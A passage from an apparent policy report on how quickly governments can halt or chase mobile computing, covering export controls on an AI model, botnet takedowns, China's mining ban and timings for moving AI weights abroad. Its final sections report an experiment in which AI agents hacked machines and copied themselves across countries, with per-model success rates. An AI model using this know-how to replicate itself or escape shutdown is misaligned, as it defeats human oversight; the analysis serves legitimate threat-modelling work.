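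Restoring access took much longer. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

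American export rules let the Commerce Department send letters like this one, which privately inform a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global reports. So the department could act the day after the warning reached Bessent.

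It is doubtful that the power covered this case. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated the remote use of cloud software as not being an export. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but covered foreign nationals from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

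A legal power can evidently produce fast results before anyone knows whether it is valid. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, because the penalties for wrongly defying it were severe and a court would have taken much longer to decide. Several weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic, without an order, to cut off a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly, though dropping one customer is a much smaller loss for a company than withdrawing its newest product.

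The order reached users and cloud servers around the world because one American company controlled the model and knew where it was running. Nobody had to search for a copy, and no owner or host resisted. The case is a good test of how fast a state can stop an authorized service, but it provides little evidence about copies running on someone else's machines without permission.

It also left substitutes available. Anthropic tested other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is right, anyone who wanted this capability could have switched to another supplier, much as tax evaders moved their deposits to havens without a treaty.

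The table separates the time governments took to decide from the time until the measure took effect.

| Case | From trigger to decision | From decision to effect |
|---|---|---|
| US freeze of Iraqi assets, 1990 | Same day | Immediate in law; 46 days for a company with hidden Iraqi ownership |
| UN embargo on Iraq, 1990 | 4 days | Immediate in law; 19 more days until the Council backed naval enforcement |
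| Russian central bank reserves, 2022 | 4 days | Same day |
| Russian banks' removal from SWIFT, 2022 | 6 days | 10 days |
| Microsoft's suspension of Nayara, 2025 | Part of a long-running sanctions program | 4 days |
| US order to Anthropic, 2026 | About 1 day after the warning to the Treasury | About 3.5 to 5 hours |

### Getting evidence from abroad

Authorities often have to identify someone before they can stop them, and a foreign company may hold the records they need. The traditional way to get those records is mutual legal assistance. An investigator sends a request through a central authority, usually in the justice ministry, to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check the request, obtain a local court order if their law requires one, collect the data and send it back the same way.

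The figure usually cited for this is ten months, the average for requests to the United States according to a 2013 report by a review group that President Obama had appointed. The European Commission used the same figure when it proposed faster rules in 2018. In 2019 the British government put the usual range at six months to two years. Both estimates are now old, but by either one the process takes months at best.

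When the law is unclear, getting data from abroad can take years. In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. This law requires American providers to produce data under their control wherever they store it. It also lets the US make agreements that allow another country's authorities to send orders directly to American companies, without going through the US Department of Justice each time. The first agreement, with Britain, came into force in October 2022, and one with Australia followed in 2024. The British government expected its agreement to cut the wait for data to weeks or even days.

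The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, goes further by setting deadlines. A judge or prosecutor in one EU country can order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. Companies from outside the EU that offer services there must name a representative to receive the orders. An authority can also order a provider to preserve data so that the user can't delete it before the disclosure request arrives.

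The eight-hour deadline took effect more than eight years after the Commission's proposal in April 2018. Most of that time went into passing the legislation and preparing for it.

The eight hours also cover only part of an investigation. They start when the provider receives the order, after an investigator has noticed the problem, identified the provider and persuaded a judge or prosecutor to sign. The eight-hour limit applies only in emergencies, which must involve an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure in a way that endangers people. The order also only produces data. If the data show that a harmful program has moved to another provider, the investigator needs another order, and if that provider doesn't serve the EU, the investigator must return to mutual legal assistance. Someone who can move a program in less than eight hours could stay ahead of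 a search that goes from one provider to the next.

### Why these cases were fast

Governments acted quickly when they already had the necessary legal power, knew whom to target and could work through a chokepoint, meaning a firm or facility that many others depend on, that would comply. Each of the slower efforts lacked at least one of these conditions for most of its history.

What states mainly lacked against profit shifting was legal power. Tax authorities knew which multinationals were involved, and the profits often appeared in published accounts. But much of the avoidance was legal, and rules for collecting the missing tax came only with the minimum tax. States also had no willing chokepoint, since the countries where the multinationals booked their profits benefited from the arrangement.

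The main obstacle for governments fighting bank secrecy was that they did not know whom to pursue, because the secrecy was meant to hide customers' names. The banks were obvious places to apply pressure, but their own countries' laws often forbade them to cooperate. The case against UBS moved quickly once American prosecutors had an informant and the bank's business in the United States was at risk.

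European goods reached Russia through third countries, and this trade had no single chokepoint because it passed through many small traders. Authorities could not always tell which of them were reselling to Russia. The EU lacked part of the legal power to stop the trade until June 2023. It then hesitated for a long time, which shows that a government with the means to act quickly may still be unwilling to.

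The fast cases depended on governments that were determined to act. That willingness matters more when a target can turn to another country. In 1990 nearly every state joined the embargo, so Iraq had few places to send its oil or money. In 2022 Russia still had large trading partners that refused to impose sanctions, but the freeze of its reserves worked because the assets were already in countries that wanted to freeze them.

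An AI company with offices, customers and contracts in the United States meets all of these conditions when the US government wants to act. An AI system running on hijacked computers in several countries might meet none of them at first. Investigators would have to find the machines, the owners might not know their computers had been hijacked, and there might be no single supplier that could shut everything down. If the system ran on rented servers, though, the cloud provider could shut it down once someone identified the account.

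## What happened when authorities pursued computing that could move?

Police have pursued criminal software across borders for decades. Criminals run it on hijacked computers in dozens of countries, and some change its apparent location every few minutes. The investigations usually took years, but the criminals often rebuilt within days or months. Hardware has moved too. When China shut down its bitcoin mines in 2021, worldwide mining capacity fell by about half. It took until the end of the year to recover, partly through machines that owners had shipped abroad.

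### Botnets and fast flux

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely. Its operators infect the computers with malicious software (malware), often through email attachments or compromised websites, and the owners seldom notice. In the usual design, each infected computer, or bot, contacts a command server for instructions to send spam, steal passwords or download more malware. Seizing that server cuts the operators off from their bots.

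Fast flux is a way of hiding the server. Computers find each other on the internet by numerical addresses, and a directory called the domain name system translates a name such as example.com into one. The owner of a name can change its address at any time and decides how long other computers may store the old one. Operators who use fast flux set that period to a few minutes and keep pointing the name at different bots from a large pool, each of which only relays traffic to the real server. By the time a court has ordered a provider to disconnect one address, the name has long since pointed to another. In double fast flux, the operators also keep changing the machines that answer directory queries about the name.

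Only the visible address moves this quickly. The server that does the work can stay in place for months, and the operators need a stock of infected machines before they can start rotating addresses. They also depend on a domain registrar, a target that moves much more slowly than the bots.

### Police operations against botnets and ransomware

Avalanche was a criminal hosting platform that used double fast flux and distributed about 20 families of malware. The volunteer security group Shadowserver described it as churning through hundreds of thousands of domain names and addresses to avoid takedown, according to iTnews' *EU, US cops kill Avalanche global crime botnet*. Criminals had used it since 2009, and German police began investigating in 2012, according to INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016). The police analyzed over 130 terabytes of captured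 data to work out how the servers were organized.

On 30 November 2016, authorities from 30 countries arrested five people, seized 39 servers and got hosting companies to take another 221 offline. The US Department of Justice (2016) counts investigators and prosecutors from more than 40 countries. The authorities also seized, blocked or redirected more than 800,000 domain names. Many kinds of malware use the date to calculate a long list of future domain names, so that bots can try another if the current one stops working. Investigators who have worked out the formula can take over names before the criminals use them and point them at a server of their own, called a sinkhole, which the bots then contact.

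The platform does not seem to have returned. But the operation only cut communication with the infected computers and did not clean them. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported a year later that 55% of them were still infected, so the German authorities kept the sinkholes running.

Police took over the botnet Emotet in January 2021 after a two-year investigation in eight countries, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). Emotet's operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. They had several hundred servers around the world, including some meant to make the network harder to take down, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Investigators gained control of the network from the inside and redirected the infected computers to police servers. That April,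 German police used this control to send the computers an update that removed Emotet.

Emotet came back in mid-November 2021, nine and a half months after the takedown. Researchers found that computers infected with another piece of malware, TrickBot, were installing a new version of Emotet. TrickBot's operators had earlier bought access through Emotet, so criminal customers and suppliers could swap roles. The rebuilt network did not depend on any of the computers that police had cleaned.

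LockBit recovered its public presence much faster. Its developers leased ransomware to partners known as affiliates. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. In February 2024 authorities from ten countries took over LockBit's main platform, shut down 34 servers in eight countries and arrested two people, according to Eurojust (2024), the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted* (Riehle, 2024) reports that they also froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and closed 14,000 other accounts. Europol called the operation "months-long" in a statement reposted in *Updating* (Dissent, 2024). French authorities had brought the case to Eurojust in April 2022, 22 months before the takedown.

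Britain's National Crime Agency said its task force seized the LockBit ransomware group's data-theft infrastructure in three countries within 12 hours, according to Industrial Cyber's *Global law enforcement agencies strike against LockBit ransomware group, disrupting operations*. Five days after the takedown, LockBit opened a new website for publishing stolen data. But in May 2024 the agency reported that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and that active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. Police had taken over the system where affiliates had accounts, which gave affiliates a reason to stay away even after the servers were back. A third round of action, by authorities from 12 countries, led to four more arrests, according to Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut*. The group nevertheless released a new version of its software in September 2025.

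Operation Endgame is a continuing campaign against malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer. Authorities from ten countries have cooperated on it since 2022, according to Eurojust, and made their first public strike in May 2024. From 15 to 19 June 2026 they disabled 326 servers and 142 domains, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). One target was StealC, a program for stealing passwords. Its operators adapted their infrastructure and had it running again in less than five months. Investigators found the new servers and struck again from 9 to 11 November, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*.

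In November, police from nine countries took down 235 servers and 257 domains, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). StealC accounted for 102 of the servers. Operation Endgame's official announcement also lists 681 infected websites that its partners cleaned.

| Operation | Time investigating before the action | Countries | What authorities took | Return of activity |
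|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche, 2016 | Over 4 years | 30 (over 40 by the US count) | 39 servers seized, 221 switched off, over 800,000 domains | No known return of the platform |
| Emotet, 2021 | 2 years | 8 | Control of several hundred servers | 9½ months |
| LockBit, 2024 | At least 22 months | 10 | Main platform and 34 servers | 5 days for the website, with far fewer affiliates |
| Endgame against StealC, 2026 | Cooperation since 2022; under 5 months for the rebuilt network | 9 in November | 102 StealC servers in November | Under 5 months after the June action |

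Endgame's second strike on StealC suggests that a team that already works together can find a rebuilt network in months. But the partners have had to hit the same targets repeatedly. Bumblebee and Trickbot were targets in May 2024, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame*, and again a year later, according to Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*. Criminals could also switch products, and StealC had already been losing customers to a rival program called Vidar before the June strike. After that strike, the security firm SpyCloud saw no massive drop in daily StealC infections.

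These operations are a biased sample, because police announce their successes and not the networks they never managed to map. The cases still show that rapid changes of address were a poor predictor of survival. Avalanche rotated its addresses constantly, yet suffered the most lasting defeat of the four. Investigators had time to study its slower-moving parts and then attacked them all at once.

### Servers beyond reach, and networks without a center

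Operators recovered more easily when police could not reach their main server. In May 2025, authorities disrupted Lumma, another password-stealing service, and seized over 2,300 domains. By July, Lumma was almost as active as before, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown*. SecurityWeek reports that Lumma's developer said police had hacked a server but could not seize it because it was in a country where they had no access. The operators set up hundreds of new control addresses within weeks and moved some of their domains to providers in Russia.

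Some hosting companies sell this kind of escape as a service. In March 2026 the provider Virtualine began offering customers an "additional protection plan". Virtualine promised that if police sent an official request about a customer's server, it would move the server to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and restart it, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). A request for evidence or removal would then trigger the move, and people worry that the same could happen with AI workloads.

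The plan did not protect Virtualine. The FBI seized its main domain in October 2026, and Presse Augsburg reports that German and Dutch police shut the provider down. A large part of StealC's rebuilt infrastructure had been running on Virtualine. The company disputed the allegations in an open letter, whose author said setting up a new name and website might take a day or less. Parts of a connected network remained reachable afterwards. Police could disrupt the company because they acted against the whole business instead of sending it requests about one server at a time.

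A peer-to-peer botnet has no command server to seize, since the infected machines pass instructions to each other. Sality was one such botnet, and at its peak it controlled up to a million computers. Europol had supported work against it since 2017, but authorities disrupted the network only on 31 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*. Four countries and two private partners redirected the bots' traffic to a sinkhole and disabled the operator's command channel. The effort took nine years, longer than any other investigation described here. Sality's main protection was that it had no single point authorities could shut down, so it did not need to relocate to evade them.

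### How long illegal websites stay up

Most attempts to remove something from the internet are requests to the hosting company or domain registrar, not joint police operations. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (2008), by computer scientists Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, measured how long removal takes. They collected lists of illegal websites, checked repeatedly whether each was still online, and compared how long sites with different types of content lasted. The table shows their main results, rounded, from data for 2007 and early 2008.

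| Type of website | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites that the imitated bank's removal firm knew about | About 4 hours | Under 1 hour |
| Phishing sites using fast flux | 4 days | 1 day |
| Fake escrow companies | 9 days | 1 day |
| Sites recruiting people to launder stolen money | 13 days | 8 days |
| Images of child sexual abuse | 30 days | 12 days |
| Illegal pharmacies using fast flux | 57 days | 59 days |

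A phishing site imitates a bank or another company to steal passwords. Banks removed these sites fastest because they stood to lose money from each one. They hired specialist firms, which contacted hosting companies anywhere in the world, and most hosts cooperated without a court order. When a bank's removal firm missed a site that others had found, the site lasted four to five days on average.

The recruitment sites also served bank fraud, since thieves need people to pass on the stolen money. But the sites harmed banks in general and rarely imitated a specific one, so no single bank had enough reason to act. Volunteers pursued the sites of fake escrow companies, which cheated buyers by pretending to hold their payments safely. Half of these escrow sites disappeared within about a day, although the volunteers had no official powers.

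The result for images of child sexual abuse is the most surprising, because this material is illegal almost everywhere and police treat it as a priority. Moore and Clayton blame the way reports were passed on. Britain's hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, got material on British servers removed quickly. If the server was abroad, the foundation passed the report to the police or to a hotline in that country instead of contacting the host. Banks' contractors contacted hosts directly. The slower route respected national responsibilities, much as mutual legal assistance does for evidence.

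The table's rows for phishing sites and pharmacies that used fast flux come close to a controlled comparison. The pharmacies lasted about 14 times as long on average. Moore and Clayton conclude that the incentives of whoever asks for removal matter more than the available penalties or the techniques for resisting it. The comparison is imperfect because a registrar may find a fake bank easier to recognize than an unlicensed pharmacy. Fast flux also had some effect. In a smaller sample from early 2007, they found that phishing domains using it lasted about 19 days, compared with less than three for ordinary phishing sites. By early 2008 the average for fast-flux phishing had fallen to four days, and defenders had evidently become better at getting the domain names suspended.

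These figures are almost two decades old, and hotlines and hosts have changed their procedures since then. A site also counts as gone in them when its address stops working, although the criminal may open another the same day. A bank that removes a site in four hours limits the number of victims per site but can still face a continuing supply of new sites.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized chips that guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find a valid answer earns new bitcoins. The number of guesses per second, called the hash rate, measures the network's total capacity. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners gather where power is cheap. For years many were in China, using coal power in the north and hydropower in the southwest.

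On 21 May 2021, a committee of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining. Provincial governments then closed mines. Sichuan, a center of bitcoin mining powered by hydropower, ordered 26 suspected mines to close by 20 June. The state shut down most of this large industry in about a month. The mines were easy to find through their electricity use. A formal nationwide ban followed in September.

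The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated where the machines were. Mining pools, in which miners combine their efforts and share the income, gave it the approximate locations of their members' internet addresses. By this measure, China's share of the world's hash rate had already fallen from 75% in September 2019 to 46% by April 2021. It was 34% in June and zero in July and August.

China's measured share of mining then jumped from zero to 22% in September. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month under a ban, so many machines must have been running in China during the summer. The Cambridge researchers think miners first hid their locations by connecting through foreign addresses, then became less careful once the immediate danger had passed. The survey used data from pools covering less than half of the network and could not detect this kind of disguise, so the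 zero reading reflects how well miners concealed their locations.

The network's total hash rate is harder to fake, because anyone can estimate it from how often miners find valid answers. It fell by 38% in June, according to the Cambridge center, and by early July it was about half its mid-May peak. Most Chinese miners had therefore switched off their machines, even if some restarted later. The total then grew by 20% in July and August and returned to its May peak in December, about five months after the low point.

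Only part of this was relocation, since manufacturers kept delivering new machines. Miners who could stay online also earned more, because the bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle to the network's capacity about every two weeks. On 3 July it lowered the difficulty by a record 28%, so each machine still running earned almost 40% more bitcoin for the same electricity (1/0.72 = 1.39).

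The machines went mainly to countries with available power and an existing mining industry:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% (as measured) | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The August shares exaggerate the movement because the total had shrunk. If the network was about three quarters of its earlier size (0.62 × 1.2 = 0.74), American capacity had grown by only a little over half while the American share doubled. Disguised Chinese machines may also have inflated the figures for other countries.

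Machines could be moved quickly, but finding somewhere to run them could take months. On 19 June, the power company cut off a BIT Mining data center in Sichuan. Two days later, the firm announced that it had delivered 320 machines to Kazakhstan and expected to have them running by 27 June. But BIT Mining had already been preparing sites abroad. Many other owners kept machines in storage for months because too few sites had spare power and electrical connections. Miners could also lose power again after moving. Kazakhstan's grid struggled with the extra demand, and its operator cut off power to miners in late January 2022.

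Covert mining has lasted in China. The 21% measured in January 2022 was almost half of the country's share before the crackdown. Miners survived by spreading out into smaller sites and using off-grid electricity, according to the Cambridge center. Reuters, citing industry data, reported in November 2025 that China was back to about 14% of the world total. The state closed the large, conspicuous mines within weeks but failed to eliminate the small ones in more than four years.

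### What carries over to AI

Relaying traffic or sending spam uses a small part of an old laptop's capacity, so almost any computer can serve as a bot, and criminals can collect hundreds of thousands of them. Few of these computers could run a large AI model, so such a model could not move to most of the replaceable machines behind fast flux.

An AI system running on a few servers with accelerators could still hide by communicating through a changing set of hijacked ordinary computers. Like Avalanche, it would have a fast-moving front and a slower center, which investigators could look for. If complete copies of the system ran independently on many machines, the closer precedent would be Sality, and seizing any one machine would achieve little.

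Recovery could also be easier for an AI system than for a criminal gang. Emotet and LockBit came back because people who knew how to rebuild them were still free, and arrests can make such a return less likely. An AI model that can set up copies of itself, as agents have done in small experiments, would have much of the knowledge needed to rebuild in its weights. Any copy the authorities missed could then start again if it found hardware.

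Mining machines are a better comparison for power and buildings, but they need very little network capacity. A machine receives a small puzzle, works on it alone and sends back a short answer, so an owner can put it in a shipping container beside a remote dam. The largest AI models run on groups of accelerators that need very fast links between them and usually more careful cooling. Rebuilding a large AI site abroad would therefore probably take longer than rebuilding a mine of the same power. Air freight would be less of an obstacle for AI servers, which are worth far more per kilogram than mining machines.

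Scattering equipment to avoid detection would also hamper an AI operator more than a miner. A thousand mining machines do as much work in a hundred small sheds as in one hall, but a large model split between the sheds would run very slowly because its parts would have to exchange data over ordinary connections. A model small enough to fit in each shed would not have this problem.

Miners had to ship their machines because the machines were the whole asset. Copying mining software to a computer abroad gains nothing unless that computer has spare capacity and its owner lets the miner keep the coins. The owner of an AI model can instead send the weights to accelerators already installed elsewhere. The months that miners spent looking for sites are therefore a guide only to how long it takes to move AI hardware.

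## How quickly can an AI workload move between data centers?

A prepared operator can start a large AI model in another country in about ten to twenty minutes if suitable accelerators are free there and the network connection is fast. The same move takes hours over a slow connection. An operator with copies already running in several countries only has to redirect users, which takes seconds or minutes.

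A full move has six steps. The operator obtains hardware at the destination, transfers the weights, loads them into the accelerators' memory, starts the software that answers requests, restores any work in progress and redirects users' requests to the new location. The table gives rough times for a model of about one terabyte (a trillion bytes).

| Step | Time for a prepared operator | What makes it longer |
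|---|---|---|
| Obtain hardware | Minutes | No suitable machines are free |
| Transfer the weights | 1 to 15 minutes | A connection of 1 gigabit per second or less (hours) |
| Load them into accelerator memory | Seconds to minutes | Slow storage |
| Start the software | 2 minutes or more | A different type of chip, or missing software |
| Restore the work | Seconds for a conversation | A training run with terabytes of extra data |
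| Redirect users | Seconds to minutes | Old addresses stored on users' computers |

### Obtaining hardware and sending the weights

A customer with a cloud account can usually order a server online and start using it within minutes, if one is available. The amount of hardware needed depends on the model. Mistral Large 4, a French model, has about a trillion parameters, or weights. All the examples in its documentation run it on eight GPUs, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. For Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model, the developer Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Fewer could serve a small number of users, since the weights would fit in the memory of one server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips.

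The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released publicly in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The format's scaling factors and some parts of the model stored at higher precision probably account for the rest. The hypothetical model that Shulman discussed in 2023 was about 50 times larger, at 80 terabytes.

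The minimum time to send a file follows from its size and the speed of the connection:

seconds = bytes × 8 / bits per second

The 8 converts file sizes, which are in bytes, to bits, the unit used for network speeds. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes, to carry it. The table also includes DeepSeek-V4 Pro, another Chinese model, whose weights take up 865 gigabytes.

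| Weights | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro (865 gigabytes) | 1 h 55 min | 12 min | 69 s |
| 1 terabyte | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 80 s |
| Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) | 3 h 28 min | 21 min | 2 min 5 s |

Real transfers are slower than the formula suggests, because connections rarely run at their full rated speed. ESnet's *Data Transfer Scorecard* sets targets for machines that send scientific data over the US Department of Energy's research network. Its target for a machine with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection is 333 gigabytes an hour, about three quarters of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, sending a terabyte takes three hours.

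Brett Snyder, an engineer at the cloud company DigitalOcean, writes that loading a 720-gigabyte model takes 9 to 10 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 2 to 3 minutes at 40. Dividing the model's size by the connection speed gives 9.6 and 2.4 minutes, so he probably calculated these times rather than measuring them. He also writes that starting a model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can take 15 to 20 minutes, which may reflect larger models or delays that the calculation omits.

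Distance also limits transfer speed. Under the internet's usual transfer protocol, a sender must pause when too much of the data it has sent is still unconfirmed by the receiver. Snyder raises this limit to 128 megabytes to load weights faster. If confirmation from another continent takes 150 milliseconds, a single connection with that setting can carry about 7 gigabits per second (134 million bytes × 8 / 0.15 seconds), even over a much faster cable. Senders can get around the limit by opening several connections at once.

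An operator moving many copies of a model only has to send the weights once. Ten copies of DeepSeek-V4 Pro would download almost 9 terabytes if each fetched its own weights from abroad. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* describes the company's software for distributing weights, which lets one machine download them and share them with the rest of its cluster, a group of closely connected servers. The slow international transfer then takes no longer for ten copies than for one.

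### Loading the model and starting the software

Once the file has arrived, a server has to read it into the accelerators' memory. Before the model can answer at full speed, the software also has to compile many small programs for the exact model and chip, test different versions and keep the fastest. For a model like DeepSeek-V4 Pro, this can take several minutes.

NVIDIA measured these steps on a server with eight of its B200 chips. Starting a copy of DeepSeek-V4 Pro took about 8 minutes. When another copy was already running in the same cluster, the new one could copy the weights and compiled programs directly from it. The new copy was then ready after 1 minute 44 seconds, of which the transfer took less than 10 seconds.

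Sending 865 gigabytes in 10 seconds requires almost 700 gigabits per second. The network cards in NVIDIA's test can each carry up to 400 gigabits per second, and a server of this kind usually has eight. At full speed, eight cards could send the weights in just over two seconds, so the measured 10 seconds may have been several times the theoretical minimum. Few operators could get a connection that fast to a data center in another country.

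NVIDIA's times and the formula together give an estimate for a whole move. At 10 gigabits per second, sending DeepSeek-V4 Pro takes about 12 minutes and starting it takes another 8, so a prepared operator would need around 20 minutes. At 100 gigabits per second, the total falls to about 9 minutes, nearly all of it for starting the software. At that point, storing the compiled programs at the destination could save more time than a faster network. But those programs only work with the same model, software and type of chip, so an operator who has to take whatever accelerators are available may have to compile them again.

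### Moving work in progress

Cloud companies could move running programs long before there were large AI models. They often rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and several can share one physical server. In *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (2005), Clark, Fraser and colleagues copied a virtual machine's memory to another server while the machine kept running. They then copied whatever had changed during the copying, and repeated this until only a little was left. Then they paused the machine, sent the rest and resumed it on the new server. A game server with players connected stopped for only 60 milliseconds.

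That pause was much shorter than the relocation time because the rest of the memory had to cross the network first. Both servers were on the same local network and used shared storage, so no disk data had to move. *CloudNet* (Wood, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2011) extended the method to distant data centers and moved four virtual machines at once between Texas and Illinois.

Accelerators made it harder to move a running workload, because software that tracked changes in a server's main memory could not see changes in accelerator memory. *Singularity* (2022), by Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a system that stops an AI job, saves its full state and resumes it from the same point, if necessary in another region. In 2024 NVIDIA released a tool that pauses a program and copies its accelerator memory into main memory, where ordinary software can save it. *PhoenixOS*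 (2025), by Wei, Huang and colleagues, describes a system that reduces the interruption by copying accelerator memory while the program keeps running. The system predicts which data each operation will change and then checks the prediction.

An AI model that is answering questions may not need any of this. While it works, it keeps a store of intermediate results, called the KV cache, for all the text it has processed so far, to avoid recalculating them for every new word. Snyder estimates that the cache for a model with 600 billion parameters could exceed 500 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Sending that much data at 10 gigabits per second would take almost 7 minutes. His figure is high for recent models, many of which use designs that shrink the cache.

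The operator can also leave the cache behind and send only the text, which is about half a megabyte. The new copy then processes the text again, which takes some computing time but avoids the large transfer. Operators can also save the cache to shared storage, and Snyder mentions software called LMCache that does this.

Often the operator doesn't have to send the text of the conversation. Moonshot AI's instructions for Kimi K3 require the customer's software to send the earlier messages, including the model's answers, with each new one. Any running copy of the model, even one in another country, can therefore continue the conversation. An AI agent working on a long task may also need its files, notes and passwords moved. These are usually small compared with the weights, although a large database would take longer to move.

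Moving a training job requires sending much more data than moving a deployed model. A common training method keeps three additional four-byte numbers for every parameter, which adds up to 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Sending them takes 16 minutes at 100 gigabits per second and 2 hours 40 minutes at 10. The operator also needs a large group of closely connected accelerators at the destination. An AI company could therefore move the service it sells much more easily than the training of its next model.

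### Copies that are already running elsewhere

A provider can do most of the work of a move in advance. If it already stores the weights in the other country, it can skip the international transfer and start a copy in about 8 minutes, based on NVIDIA's measurement. If one copy is already running there, the provider can add several more at once, each in under two minutes. If enough copies are running there to handle all the users, the provider only has to redirect traffic.

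Many providers send requests through a system that chooses among several data centers, and changing its settings can divert new requests within seconds. Others change the address in the domain name system, the internet's directory, then wait for users' computers to discard the old one. As with fast flux, this can take a few minutes. Users may lose an answer that was being written during the switch and have to ask again.

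Keeping accelerators idle for this purpose is expensive. Snyder gives a price of $27.52 an hour, or about $20,000 a month, for a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. But a provider with customers in several regions has another reason to run copies near them, and each site can then serve as a backup for the others. The main limit is how many extra users the remaining sites can take. If a provider has three equally busy sites and loses one, the other two must each handle 50% more work.

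Copies in different countries also need to stay up to date. Some companies send only the changes to the weights between clusters during training, according to NVIDIA, which is testing support for this method. The provider can therefore make one large transfer and then smaller ones, all before it has any reason to leave a country. A state that measures relocation time from the provider's decision to leave will count only the few seconds needed to redirect users.

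### Palisade Research's chain of copies

All these times assume that the operator has permission to use the destination hardware. The Palisade Research test mentioned earlier gives some measurements for unauthorized moves, although the researchers owned or rented the machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave a single prompt to an agent running on a machine in Canada. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a working copy of itself. That copy did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy then installed another in India.

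The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, but the last copy was working and could have continued. Each copy included the weights, the software for running them, the agent's tools and the original prompt, so it could keep working if somebody shut down the machine it had come from.

Sending the weights was probably a small part of the 54 minutes. If each parameter took up two bytes, the file was about 54 gigabytes, which would take 7 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. The agent also had to find a way into each machine, install the software and get it running. A prepared operator could move DeepSeek-V4 Pro, whose file is 16 times as large, in less than half the time.

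The chain across four countries was one successful run, so it is weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work. Most of the evidence on success rates comes from over 1,000 experiments, mainly between separate software environments on the same server. The next table shows results for the first hop, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. Anthropic makes the Claude Opus models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

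| Model | Attempts | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 29 | 12 (33%) |

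Claude Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 of its 37 attempts but produced a working copy in only six, so it had more trouble starting the software than transferring the weights. Newer models are much better at starting the software. Refusals also lowered the overall success rates. GPT-5.4 declined the task in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all runs.

Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell to 9% on the second hop and 6% on the third, where the machines had different weaknesses. If the smaller Qwen model kept its 33% success rate on every hop, it would complete three in a row about one time in 27.

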